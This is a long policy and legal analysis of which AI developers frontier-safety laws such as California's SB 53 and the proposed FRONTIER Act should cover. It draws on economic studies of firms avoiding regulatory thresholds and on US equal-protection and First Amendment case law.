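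Anthropic's fullest response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, didn't address the compute threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to four criticisms about the overriding of state laws, the power to block a model, the amount of harm that would justify blocking one, and whether the bill took account of the summer's incidents. His discussion of "risk thresholds" was about the amount of harm, which the draft sets at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. He said that these figures came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

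Advocates of stricter regulation also criticised the bill. Ramakrishnan, co-author of the paper on regulating companies, called it "astonishingly bad", according to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gives officials much less power to make rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. He also criticised its lack of government licensing for auditors. Most of these critics were more concerned about how little power the bill would give the government over the firms it covered than about how many firms it would cover.

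The coverage test could still affect exempt firms, because the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $100 million a year and spends $600 million on research. California already requires it to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would have no federal duties under the June framework's test. If Congress adopted that test and also overrode California's rules for firms the federal law didn't cover, the developer would lose its California duties.

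## How firms respond when rivals are exempt

A threshold that suits the market when a law takes effect may become a poor fit as firms and customers react to it. A developer might stop growing just below the threshold, customers might move to an exempt rival, or a company might split itself into parts that are each too small to be covered. If enough of this happens, the covered firm, A, can argue that exempting its rival, B, defeats the purpose of the law, which is a stronger objection than that the two are equally blameworthy. Economists have measured these reactions in several older fields of regulation.

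### The cost of compliance for a small firm

The usual economic case for exempting small firms is that much of the cost of compliance is about the same for firms of any size. A developer with 30 employees needs a safety framework and someone to report incidents, just as one with 5,000 does. Compliance typically has a fixed cost plus a cost that grows with revenue. As a hypothetical example, complying with an AI law might cost $5 million a year plus 0.1 cents per dollar of revenue.

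| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $50 million | $5.05 million | 10.1 cents |
| Mid-sized | $510 million | $5.51 million | 1.08 cents |
| Large | $20 billion | $25 million | 0.125 cents |

The small developer pays about 80 times as much per dollar of revenue as the large one. If it makes a profit of 8 cents on each dollar, the duty would turn that into a loss.

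Real figures from American securities law are consistent with this. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of public companies to assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check the assessment. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) cites a trade association's estimate that this cost the average multibillion-dollar company about 0.5 per cent of revenue, but could cost small companies nearly 3 per cent. Trade associations have an interest in high estimates, but GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also concluded that the Act's costs were proportionally heavier for smaller companies. Among the 96 companies GAO sampled, those without an exemption had costs only 19 per cent higher than those with one, though GAO warned that the sample was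 too unrepresentative to generalise from.

Fixed costs justify an exemption only if the duty would prevent less harm than it costs. This is often true of small firms, because in many industries danger grows with size. A bakery with a tenth of the customers can poison only about a tenth as many people. A small AI developer is different if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, since one customer may be enough. A duty that prevented $50 million of expected harm at the small developer in the table would be worth imposing, even though complying would cost the firm a tenth of its revenue.

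### Staying below the threshold

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, creating a health and safety committee and sending the government monthly details of their employment contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007, with their main estimates based on manufacturers in 2000. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. Compared with that pattern, France had too many firms just below 50 employees, too few between 50 and about 58, and somewhat too few at every larger size. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly 49 the next year, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47.

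Garicano and colleagues estimated from this pattern that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of French GDP, mostly because wages could not fall far enough to prevent unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 per cent. Nearly all of this smaller loss is the cost of compliance, and only 0.02 per cent is output lost because firms are the wrong size. The estimates also leave out wider benefits, such as savings in public healthcare if the safety committees prevent accidents, so they are weak evidence that the duties were a mistake, though they are good evidence that firms respond to a threshold.

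Some of these firms may have hidden workers rather than stayed small. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a French policy brief, urges caution about cost estimates that assume firms of 50 or more comply. According to the Paris School of Economics summary, a significant proportion of companies deliberately reported fewer workers than they had, and compliance seemed to depend on the number they declared. Garicano and colleagues had considered this possibility but doubted that it explained much, because the government employed about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and because firms just below the threshold also worked their staff longer hours, which they would have no reason to do if they were only hiding workers. Both explanations could be partly right. False reporting harms the economy less than staying small does, because the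 firm still grows, but it undermines the law more, since people in a workplace of 60 lose protections that the legislature meant them to have.

A threshold can also affect firms far from it. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) studied the abolition of a payroll tax that had risen abruptly at a certain firm size. They found that the tax had reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18 per cent, and that the distortions extended far beyond it. A firm that never grows past the threshold can't become a much larger one, so counting only the firms bunched just below the threshold misses some of the harm.

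#### The Sarbanes-Oxley threshold

Gao and colleagues studied a monetary threshold: the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed Section 404 for companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. Once a company passed that figure, it could not easily regain its exemption. The study compared exempt and covered companies before the rules were introduced (January 1999 to September 2001) and after (June 2003 to December 2005), using 6,946 annual observations of companies worth no more than $150 million.

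After the change, exempt companies were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to keep their float below $75 million than the comparison predicted. Those with a float of at least $45 million, which were most at risk of losing the exemption, cut their investment by 3.3 per cent of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. They also became more likely to pay cash to shareholders, which reduces the value of a company's shares. Exempt companies used cheaper tactics too. The test used the share price on one day each year, at the end of the second quarter, and these companies published more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter.

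The study doesn't establish why managers wanted the exemption. They may have been saving shareholders' money or avoiding controls that limited their own freedom. It also doesn't show that the exemption was bad policy, because it doesn't compare the lost investment with the savings in compliance costs. The two periods differed in other ways too, including a cut in dividend taxes in 2003, though the tax cut should also have affected the covered companies.

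#### Whether an AI developer would stay small

A leading developer is unlikely to hold down its revenue to avoid SB 53's duties for large developers, which start at $500 million in annual revenue. Under the invented compliance costs, crossing that threshold would add about $5.5 million a year in expenses. A developer that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need about $28 million in additional revenue to cover that. Only a company that expected its revenue to settle between $500 million and $528 million would have a reason to stay below the threshold. A developer whose revenue doubled every year would pass through that range in about a month.

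The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a training run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations could trim it by 3 per cent and fall below the American threshold with almost no loss of capability. A leader planning 3 × 10^26 would have to give up two-thirds of its training compute, which would hurt it far more than the paperwork would. Staying below the threshold is therefore most plausible for developers slightly behind the leaders. They would gain little from it in California, where the duties on less wealthy frontier developers are light, but more in the European Union, where the full set of duties begins at 10^25 operations. However, the European Commission can designate models below that threshold, which reduces the incentive to stay under it.

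Legislators can also make a financial test harder to manipulate by basing it on a longer period. American companies needed to depress their share price for only one day a year. The FRONTIER Act would count revenue and spending over 36 months, so a developer could not escape its upper tiers by delaying a few invoices until January.

### Moving the activity to exempt firms

A law can also fail because the regulated firms shrink and less regulated ones take their place. Since 1978 the US government has identified each year which counties fail its air quality standards. Polluting plants in those counties must install specific equipment, and the rules and their enforcement are stricter for larger plants. *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) used data on plants from 1963 to 1992. Failing the standards reduced the number of new plants in polluting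 industries by 26 to 45 per cent, compared with counties that met them. Industries with bigger plants reacted most, and production shifted towards companies with a single plant, which faced less regulation.

Becker and Henderson concluded that the shift to small new plants and the exemptions for large plants built before the rules both contributed to environmental degradation. Cleaner equipment at the covered plants may have outweighed this damage, so the air would not necessarily have been cleaner without the rules. Moving a factory from a dirty county to a clean one may even help if fewer people live there. The shift was also more towards smaller companies than smaller plants. In their working paper *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, they reported that regulation made some new plants 50 to 100 per cent larger when they opened, but that plants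 more than ten years old did not differ in size.

Mortgage lending shifted from banks to shadow banks on a larger scale. Shadow banks lend without taking deposits, so many of the rules for ordinary banks don't apply to them. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, report that these lenders nearly doubled their share of new American home loans between 2007 and 2015. To find out why, they compared parts of the country that were affected to different degrees by four increases in the regulatory burden on banks, including higher capital requirements. Banks cut their lending more where the burden was greater, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

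Their model attributed about 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30 per cent to better technology. These are shares of the shadow banks' growth, so they don't show how much lending the regulated banks lost. The split also depends on the model. An earlier version gave 55 and 35 per cent, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. In a later paper, Buchak and colleagues found that disruptions to the market where lenders sell their loans affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did.

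#### When displacement cancels the benefit

Amit Seru, who co-wrote the mortgage study, argued in a lecture that regulators must analyse a policy's effects on banks and shadow banks together (Seru 2019). The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose covered developers have 100 million users and cause 40 serious accidents a year, or four for every 10 million users. A new duty reduces the rate to one for every 10 million, but 20 million users move to exempt developers.

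If the exempt developers still cause four accidents for every 10 million users, there will be 16 accidents in total, 24 fewer than without the law. If they are much more careless and cause ten, the total will be 28. At that higher rate, the law would not reduce accidents if a third of the users moved, and would increase them if more did. Displacement therefore usually makes a selective law less effective, but it eliminates the benefit only if many users move or the exempt firms are much more dangerous than the covered firms were before the law.

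Customers can switch to an exempt rival less easily in frontier AI than in mortgage lending. A loan from a shadow bank is much like a loan from a bank, whereas a business that needs the best available model can't get it from a developer a year behind. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't change what customers are buying, so it gives them no reason to leave. They are more likely to leave if the law delays a model or makes it refuse more requests.

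However, the average user may be a poor guide to how much risk moves to exempt firms. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards will accept a weaker one if it is good enough, so a large share of the risk could move even if only a tiny share of users did. Exempt firms can also build on other people's work. According to Chicago Booth, online shadow banks relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support the American mortgage market. Similarly, a small AI developer can start from a powerful model whose parameters are public. This seems to be the most serious way that exempting small developers could undermine an AI safety law.

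Developers are less likely to move frontier training itself to exempt firms. A new firm that trained a frontier model would escape only the duties that depend on wealth. Researchers who started one would give up their old employer's chips, data and customers, and avoiding a few million dollars of compliance work is a weak reason to do that.

### Splitting a firm or a project

A French company that wanted 50 workers could create two companies with 25 each. It would have to file two sets of accounts and show that the companies really operated separately. Garicano and colleagues checked whether such splitting explained their results by looking at firms that belonged to no larger group, and found the same excess of firms just below 50 employees. When they counted workers by group instead of by company, the break at 50 became less pronounced, which suggests that some groups had split themselves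 up but that most of the effect had another cause.

Splitting into subsidiaries would do little to help an AI developer avoid obligations under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because both count affiliates' revenue. A developer with $800 million in revenue would still count as large if it split into two subsidiaries with $400 million each. It would have to sell one of them to independent owners, giving up control of that subsidiary and its profits.

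Splitting a project is more plausible, because a contract can connect companies that have no common owner. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and license it to another, which adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds California's threshold, but it's unclear under the law which company, if either, has trained it. A developer might also hire a small contractor for risky work, such as removing a model's refusals for a government customer. Legislators could specify who takes on the duties when several companies build one model, which a revenue rule for affiliates doesn't do.

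### The first year of the AI laws

SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August, so it is too early to judge whether companies have changed their plans. California is also still settling how its law will work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, lists which companies should be subject to such policies among the design choices the state faces as implementation begins. Developers can't plan precisely around a threshold while its meaning is uncertain.

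Economists won't be able to repeat the French study on frontier developers, even after several years, because there are too few developers. Garicano and colleagues had data on about 200,000 manufacturers a year, so the unusually large number with 49 employees could not be chance. If three AI developers out of a dozen stop training just below 10^26 operations, they may be avoiding the law or may have run out of money. Better evidence would come from internal documents that discuss the threshold, or from developers that change a training plan shortly after a legislature changes the threshold.

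Compliance costs will be similarly hard to measure. The reports SB 53 requires cover safety and incidents, so they won't show what compliance costs. Developers' estimates will also be hard to interpret, because at least twelve companies had already adopted safety frameworks. For a company that would have written a framework anyway, the law's cost is only the additional expense, such as reporting to the state.

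### Handicapping the leaders or entrenching them

Covered firms sometimes complain that selective duties handicap them against exempt rivals. But critics such as David Sacks accuse the leading developers of wanting regulation because it protects them from competition. Both sides can be right, because they are usually comparing the leaders with different rivals.

In the example above, a law that exempted developers with revenue below $500 million would cost the large developer 0.125 cents per dollar and the small developer nothing. The mid-sized developer, which has just passed the threshold, would pay 1.08 cents. The large developer would have a slight disadvantage against the small one and a larger advantage over the mid-sized one. Without the exemption, the small developer would pay 10.1 cents per dollar, and the large developer would be much better protected from competition. An exemption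 for small firms reduces entrenchment overall, but it leaves an obstacle where a growing firm crosses the threshold.

The older studies give the handicap claim some support. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) used nearly 1.2 million observations of American plants from 1972 to 1993 and found that stricter air quality rules reduced productivity by about 2.6 per cent at the polluting plants that survived. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French rules made small firms about 6 per cent larger and large firms about 5 per cent smaller. Small firms gained partly because large ones hired fewer people, which held down everyone's wages. This wage effect is unlikely in AI if compliance costs a leading firm a fraction of a cent per dollar.

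The best evidence for entrenchment is Becker and Henderson's finding that large old plants benefited from being exempt from the rules for new ones. An established factory could keep its old equipment, while a newcomer had to buy better. The AI laws don't protect leading developers this way, because they must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. They would have a similar advantage if a future law required approval for new models but let companies keep selling existing ones.

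The delay caused by an obligation may matter more than the expense of complying. If an outside verifier takes two months to assess A's model, B could release a similar one first and win customers that A never gets back. But hospitals and banks may prefer a developer that an independent body has checked, so the assessment could also help A sell. Which effect is larger probably depends on the customer, and a duty to publish a framework is unlikely to have much of either effect.

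Legislators can reduce both problems without treating A and B identically. They could phase in the expensive duties between, say, $300 million and $1 billion in revenue, so that no single sale triggers all of them. They could also pay for standard safety tests that any developer can use, which would lower the fixed cost for small firms and weaken the case for exempting them. Neither measure would stop a dangerous user from moving to an exempt developer. Preventing that requires applying the basic safeguards against catastrophic misuse to every developer whose model could enable such misuse, whatever its revenue.

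## Selective laws in United States courts

If legislators keep B's exemption, A can ask a court to strike the law down. Its most obvious argument relies on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids any state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". Companies count as persons for this purpose, and courts hold Congress to much the same standard through the Fifth Amendment. A would very probably lose, though its chances improve if the law requires A to publish something.

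### Comparing a law's coverage with its purpose

The Equal Protection Clause must do more than require officials to apply each law evenly. *Equal Protection of the Laws*, an encyclopedia article, points out that otherwise a state could refuse to employ blue-eyed people, as long as it rejected every blue-eyed applicant. But the clause can't forbid every unequal law, because nearly all laws treat some people differently from others.

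In 1949, the philosopher Joseph Tussman and the constitutional scholar Jacobus tenBroek proposed a test that falls between these extremes. It compares the people a law covers with the people who contribute to the "mischief" the law aims to prevent. Under their test, a classification is reasonable if the two groups are the same. Otherwise, the law is underinclusive, overinclusive or, like the compute threshold in the earlier example with 100 developers, both.

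Tussman and tenBroek were harsher on overinclusive laws, which burden innocent people, than on underinclusive ones. Their example was King Herod, who ordered the death of a whole group of infants because one of them might someday overthrow him. They thought an underinclusive law was also unequal on its face, but recognised that legislatures work under difficulties and that courts had therefore allowed many such laws to stand.

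Their test doesn't include blame, so it changes A's complaint. If a law is meant to prevent catastrophes, what matters is whether B's models could help cause one.

Courts closely scrutinize laws that classify people by race or sex, or that restrict a fundamental right such as free speech. They apply rational-basis review to ordinary economic laws, which requires only that the classification be rationally related to a legitimate purpose.

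### Advertising on trucks

The facts in *Railway Express Agency, Inc. et al. v. New York*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1949, were similar to A's complaint. A New York City traffic regulation banned advertising vehicles but let a business put notices on its own delivery vehicles if it used them for its normal work and not mainly for advertising. Railway Express had about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold advertising space on their sides. A court fined it over posters for Camel cigarettes, a circus and a radio station.

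The company argued that a poster on its truck was no more distracting than the same poster on the advertiser's own truck. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, called this analysis "superficial". He wrote that the city might have concluded that owners who advertised their own goods caused less distraction because of the kind or amount of advertising they used, and that the Court lacked the "omniscience" to say this was wrong. The company also pointed to the bright displays in Times Square, which the city had not banned. Douglas replied that equal protection didn't require a city to eliminate all evils of the same kind or none.

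Nobody had to prove that the owners' posters were less distracting. It was enough that city officials could reasonably have thought so.

### Lenses and ready-made glasses

Six years later, in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law restricting opticians, who grind lenses and fit frames. The law barred them from duplicating a broken lens, or putting a customer's old lenses into new frames, without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. It exempted shops selling ready-made glasses.

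A lower court had found the prescription unnecessary, because an optician could measure the power of a lens from a fragment of it. Douglas, again writing for the Court, conceded that the law might be "needless" and "wasteful" in many cases. But the legislature might have concluded that opticians needed a prescription often enough to justify requiring one every time, or might have wanted to encourage eye examinations that could detect disease.

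Douglas wrote of the exemption that reform "may take one step at a time", beginning with whatever part of a problem legislators think most acute. The clause prohibited only "invidious discrimination". For all the Court knew, ready-made glasses were a small business in Oklahoma, or needed a different kind of regulation.

### Satellite dishes on rooftops

Judges were most permissive of selective laws in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). A 1984 federal law required cable television systems to have a franchise from the local government, but exempted those that served only buildings under common ownership or management and didn't use public land. Some operators put a satellite dish on one roof and ran wires to neighbouring buildings. They needed a franchise if the buildings had different owners and managers but not if one landlord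 owned them all, though the equipment could be identical.

The appeals court couldn't think of a reason for the distinction and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for one. The FCC replied that it knew of none beyond those a judge in the case had already suggested. The appeals court then held the distinction unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

Justice Clarence Thomas offered two possible reasons. Tenants with one landlord can bargain with the operator through that landlord, so they may need less protection. And when a block has several owners, the first operator to install a dish can connect the building next door for the price of a few feet of cable, while a competitor would need another dish. The first operator might therefore get a monopoly.

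It didn't matter whether Congress had thought of either reason. A challenger has to disprove every conceivable justification, and legislators can rely on "rational speculation" without evidence. Exactly where they draw the line between regulated and unregulated firms is "virtually unreviewable".

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result because he thought Congress had wanted to leave landlords free to use their own property. But he complained in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that the majority's test was "tantamount to no review at all". He thought Congress needed more than a conceivable reason to burden one group and spare a similar one. He also doubted that Congress had been trying to spare small systems, since it had dropped an older exemption for those with fewer than 50 subscribers.

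Under the majority's test, California could defend SB 53's revenue threshold by suggesting that richer firms can more easily afford compliance, or that their models have more users. It wouldn't have to show that the legislature chose $500 million for either reason. Neither the political bargaining over the figure nor the small difference in revenue between developers just above and just below it would matter.

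### Justice Jackson's warning

Justice Robert Jackson also voted against Railway Express, but he was much more suspicious of selective laws than Douglas was. He preferred that courts strike down a regulation for being unequal rather than for depriving people of liberty or property without due process. He pointed out that a due process ruling may leave governments unable to regulate the conduct at all, while a ruling that the regulation is unequal still lets them regulate it if they cover more people.

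He thought unequal laws were dangerous because officials could impose them on a few people and "escape the political retribution" that would follow if the laws affected many. A ban on all truck advertising would have offended New York's big newspapers, whose trucks carried advertisements just as distracting as a cigarette poster. The city would have needed a much better justification for that ban than for one that spared the newspapers.

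The bargaining over SB 53's revenue threshold similarly left fewer firms with a reason to fight the bill. But the bargain also removed the independent audits, so the remaining firms did not end up with the harsher duties Jackson might have feared. Those firms are also rich enough to lobby for themselves. His warning would be more worrying if a law imposed heavy duties on a few small laboratories and exempted Google and Microsoft.

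Douglas's approach has a practical advantage, because if Oklahoma had to regulate every seller of glasses at once, it might regulate none. As Jackson pointed out, a ruling on equality leaves a government legally free to pass a broader law, but legislators may lack the votes to pass one, and meanwhile the public loses whatever protection the narrower law gave it. The weakness of "one step at a time" is that it doesn't require a legislature to take another step. Oklahoma could exempt ready-made glasses forever, and the Court didn't ask whether it planned any further regulation.

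Jackson asked whether a city can stop people who contribute to a danger for hire but let others who contribute "in the same way and to the same degree" continue. A could have asked the same question. Jackson answered that the city could, though "not merely" because this would reduce the danger. A ban on advertising on red trucks would also reduce the number of distracting posters, but it would be absurd. He wanted a real difference between the two groups, and thought that acting for oneself and selling a service to others were different enough. He added that renting out truck space could grow into "an obnoxious enterprise".

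That difference is surprisingly small, given that he had just denied that the banned posters were more hazardous than the permitted ones. But his test would still be harder for California to meet than the one in the cable case. The state would have to show that revenue is related to catastrophic risk or to the cost of preventing it, and there is little evidence that revenue measures danger.

### When challengers win

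In *Successful Rational Basis Claims in the Supreme Court from the 1971 Term*, Farrell (1999) counted ten rational-basis claims that succeeded in 25 years and a hundred that failed. He couldn't find a pattern in which cases the Court chose to examine more closely. But in the successful cases, the justices typically looked for the law's actual purpose or checked whether the record supported the government's claims.

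One of these cases, *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), shows how an exemption can count against the government. A Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, though nursing homes and fraternity houses didn't need one. The city cited concerns about crowding and flooding at the site. The Court said these concerns applied equally to the exempt buildings and concluded that the real reason was prejudice.

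Uber and the delivery company Postmates briefly succeeded with a similar argument. In 2019 California passed AB 5, which made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors but exempted many kinds of business. The two companies complained that a dog-walking app with much the same business model was exempt, and that the bill's main author had publicly attacked them. In 2023 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the claim proceed. A larger panel of the same court rejected it in *Olson v. California* (2024), holding that legislators could rationally have thought ride and delivery companies were the worst offenders.

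This precedent is bad for a covered AI developer because federal trial judges in California have to follow it, and the dog-walking app was at least as good a comparison for Uber as B is for A. A would do better with evidence that the state had exempted local firms in order to hurt outsiders. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected Alabama's attempt to promote its own insurers by taxing those from other states more heavily. But SB 53's revenue threshold is the same for every developer, wherever it is based.

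### Singling out one firm

Equal protection also covers a person whom officials single out as an individual rather than as a member of a group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), Grace Olech asked her village to connect her house to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement across her land, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. She said the village was angry about an earlier lawsuit. The Court held that she could sue as a "class of one" if officials had intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis.

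Justice Stephen Breyer worried that any unhappy applicant for a permit might now bring a constitutional case, and thought it important that Olech had alleged ill will. The Court limited such claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), which barred public employees from bringing them. It explained that some decisions inevitably involve choosing among individuals. If a police officer can stop only one of many speeding drivers, that driver can't claim unequal treatment just because the others weren't stopped.

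A class-of-one claim therefore wouldn't help A much against SB 53, which applies a published test to every developer. The claim would help more if an official used the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend A's model but left B's on sale. Even then, A would need to show that the models were alike in every relevant way, and a regulator could usually find a technical difference.

The Constitution separately forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. In 1943 Congress cut off the pay of three named government employees it suspected of subversion. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Lovett* (1946) that this was punishment. But a law can name someone without being a bill of attainder. After President Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law taking custody of his papers, and the Court upheld it in 1977 because its purpose was to preserve the papers, not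 to punish him.

A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2018, when it upheld a ban meant to protect government computers by barring government use of software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company that Congress had named. A duty to undergo an audit or publish a framework looks even less like punishment. The earlier example of a law covering the closed class of companies that trained a very large model before 2026 might meet the requirement that the targets be identifiable. But to call it a bill of attainder, A would still have to show that the duty punished those firms. A permanent ban on their training new models would be much easier to challenge.

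### Why speech changes the test

*Railway Express Agency v. New York*, an encyclopedia entry on the truck case, notes that nobody in the case mentioned the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Supreme Court did not give ordinary advertising much protection until the 1970s. In *Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993), a city tried to reduce clutter by removing 62 street racks of commercial publications, but kept well over a thousand newspaper racks that were equally ugly. The city would probably have won under rational-basis review. Because the case involved speech, the Court required a reasonable fit between the ban and its purpose, and the city lost.

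Courts worry more about gaps in laws on speech because a gap may show that the government dislikes a particular speaker or message. *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) is the most useful case for a large firm. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Minneapolis Star's publisher paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court held the tax unconstitutional, partly because it applied specially to the press and partly because the exemption left a few large newspapers to pay the whole tax. The company didn't have to prove that legislators wanted to censor it.

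The justices thought the exemption looked more like a penalty on the largest papers than a kindness to struggling small ones. The state could have called it a kindness, as legislators do with exemptions for AI startups. Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that the newspaper would have paid more under the ordinary sales tax, from which it was exempt. The majority did not want judges to calculate whether a special tax was heavier than the general one, because judges might get it wrong and the state could still threaten to raise the special tax.

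In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. California said the games made children aggressive, but it had not restricted cartoons, films or books, and a parent or even an uncle could still buy a child the game. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to have a compelling purpose and be narrowly tailored to it. It called the ban "wildly underinclusive" and said this alone was enough to defeat it. California had given no persuasive reason for singling out video games among things with similar effects.

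A law can survive even strict scrutiny when it leaves similar conduct unregulated. Florida barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Lanell Williams-Yulee, who had signed a letter asking for donations, objected that candidates' committees could ask and candidates could then write thank-you notes. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the rule 5–4. It said that the Constitution has no separate rule against underinclusive laws and that a state could deal with its most pressing concern first. Florida had a believable reason for the distinction, since a lawyer may find it harder to refuse a judge in person than to refuse a committee.

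#### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The law named both companies, but would cover other apps controlled by foreign adversaries only if the president designated them. It exempted apps used mainly for product or travel reviews. TikTok argued that exempt apps could collect just as much data about Americans.

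The federal appeals court in Washington rejected TikTok's arguments in December 2024, including its claims about equal protection and bills of attainder. The Supreme Court considered only the First Amendment and upheld the law in January 2025. It assumed that the Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than the test in the video games case. The justices found singling out TikTok justified because China could use its control over the company to obtain data on about 170 million American users. They said a law aimed at a different speaker would need its own analysis.

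The newspapers and game sellers won because the states couldn't justify singling them out, whereas Florida and Congress could point to a relevant difference. The number of exempt firms wasn't decisive. Requiring such a justification is close to what A wanted, but A gets this more careful review only when a law affects speech, and even then the test isn't the firms' relative blame.

### Duties to publish a safety framework

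A law that requires a company to publish a safety framework compels it to speak. The First Amendment also protects against compelled speech, though businesses have less protection when they state facts about their own products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to warn clients that they might owe court costs. Such a disclosure must be factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The Court added that a disclosure rule generally can't be challenged merely because it addresses only part of a problem.

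If this lenient test applied to SB 53, B's exemption would be nearly as easy to defend as under equal protection. Much of a safety framework consists of facts, such as which tests a developer runs and who can stop a release, but it also includes judgements about how a model might cause a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable. A could argue that these judgements are opinions on a controversial subject.

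The Ninth Circuit accepted an argument like this in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report whether and how their rules dealt with hate speech, extremism and other disputed categories. The court held that this probably compelled companies to express opinions, and applied strict scrutiny. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it requires a developer to describe how it controls its own product, not to define extremism. Still, a developer that thought talk of AI catastrophes was exaggerated could make a serious argument that the state was forcing it to treat the idea as credible in public.

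Under strict scrutiny, a gap in a disclosure law's coverage can weigh heavily against it. California required some clinics for pregnant women to post a notice about free and low-cost state services, including abortion. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court found the rule "wildly underinclusive" because most clinics that served poor women didn't have to post the notice. A could likewise ask why a law meant to inform the public about catastrophic risk requires a framework from A but not from B.

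California would have a better answer than it had about the clinics, because B would still have to publish transparency reports and the public would get some information. The state could also argue that a catastrophe at a company with many users might be harder to contain, but that argument would be weak if B's model were just as powerful and its revenue only $20 million lower. A court might strike down only the duty to publish and leave in place the duty to report incidents to officials. An audit requirement would be even harder to challenge on this ground, because auditors would mostly inspect what a company does.

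#### xAI's lawsuit against California

A case about a different disclosure law, California's AB 2013, may determine how much protection developers have. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no revenue or compute threshold, so it is much less selective than SB 53.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's law on disclosing AI training data three days before it took effect. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* lists its grounds as the First Amendment, due process, and the rule against taking property without compensation. The company said disclosure would destroy trade secrets and give its competitors "a roadmap". According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), it also called the law too vague.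 These objections concern the disclosures the law requires rather than its choice of which developers must make them.

In early March a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement, since the state hadn't ruled it out. But he found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that refusing to suspend the law is different from declaring it constitutional.

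xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* gives 15 May as the date of its opening brief and 15 July as the date for California's reply. On 22 July the Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for more protection of speech, filed a brief on California's side. Its statement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, says governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products. If the appeals court agrees, laws requiring safety frameworks will be easier to defend. If it treats even a summary of training data as protected opinion, they will be in trouble, and their exemptions will face harder questions.

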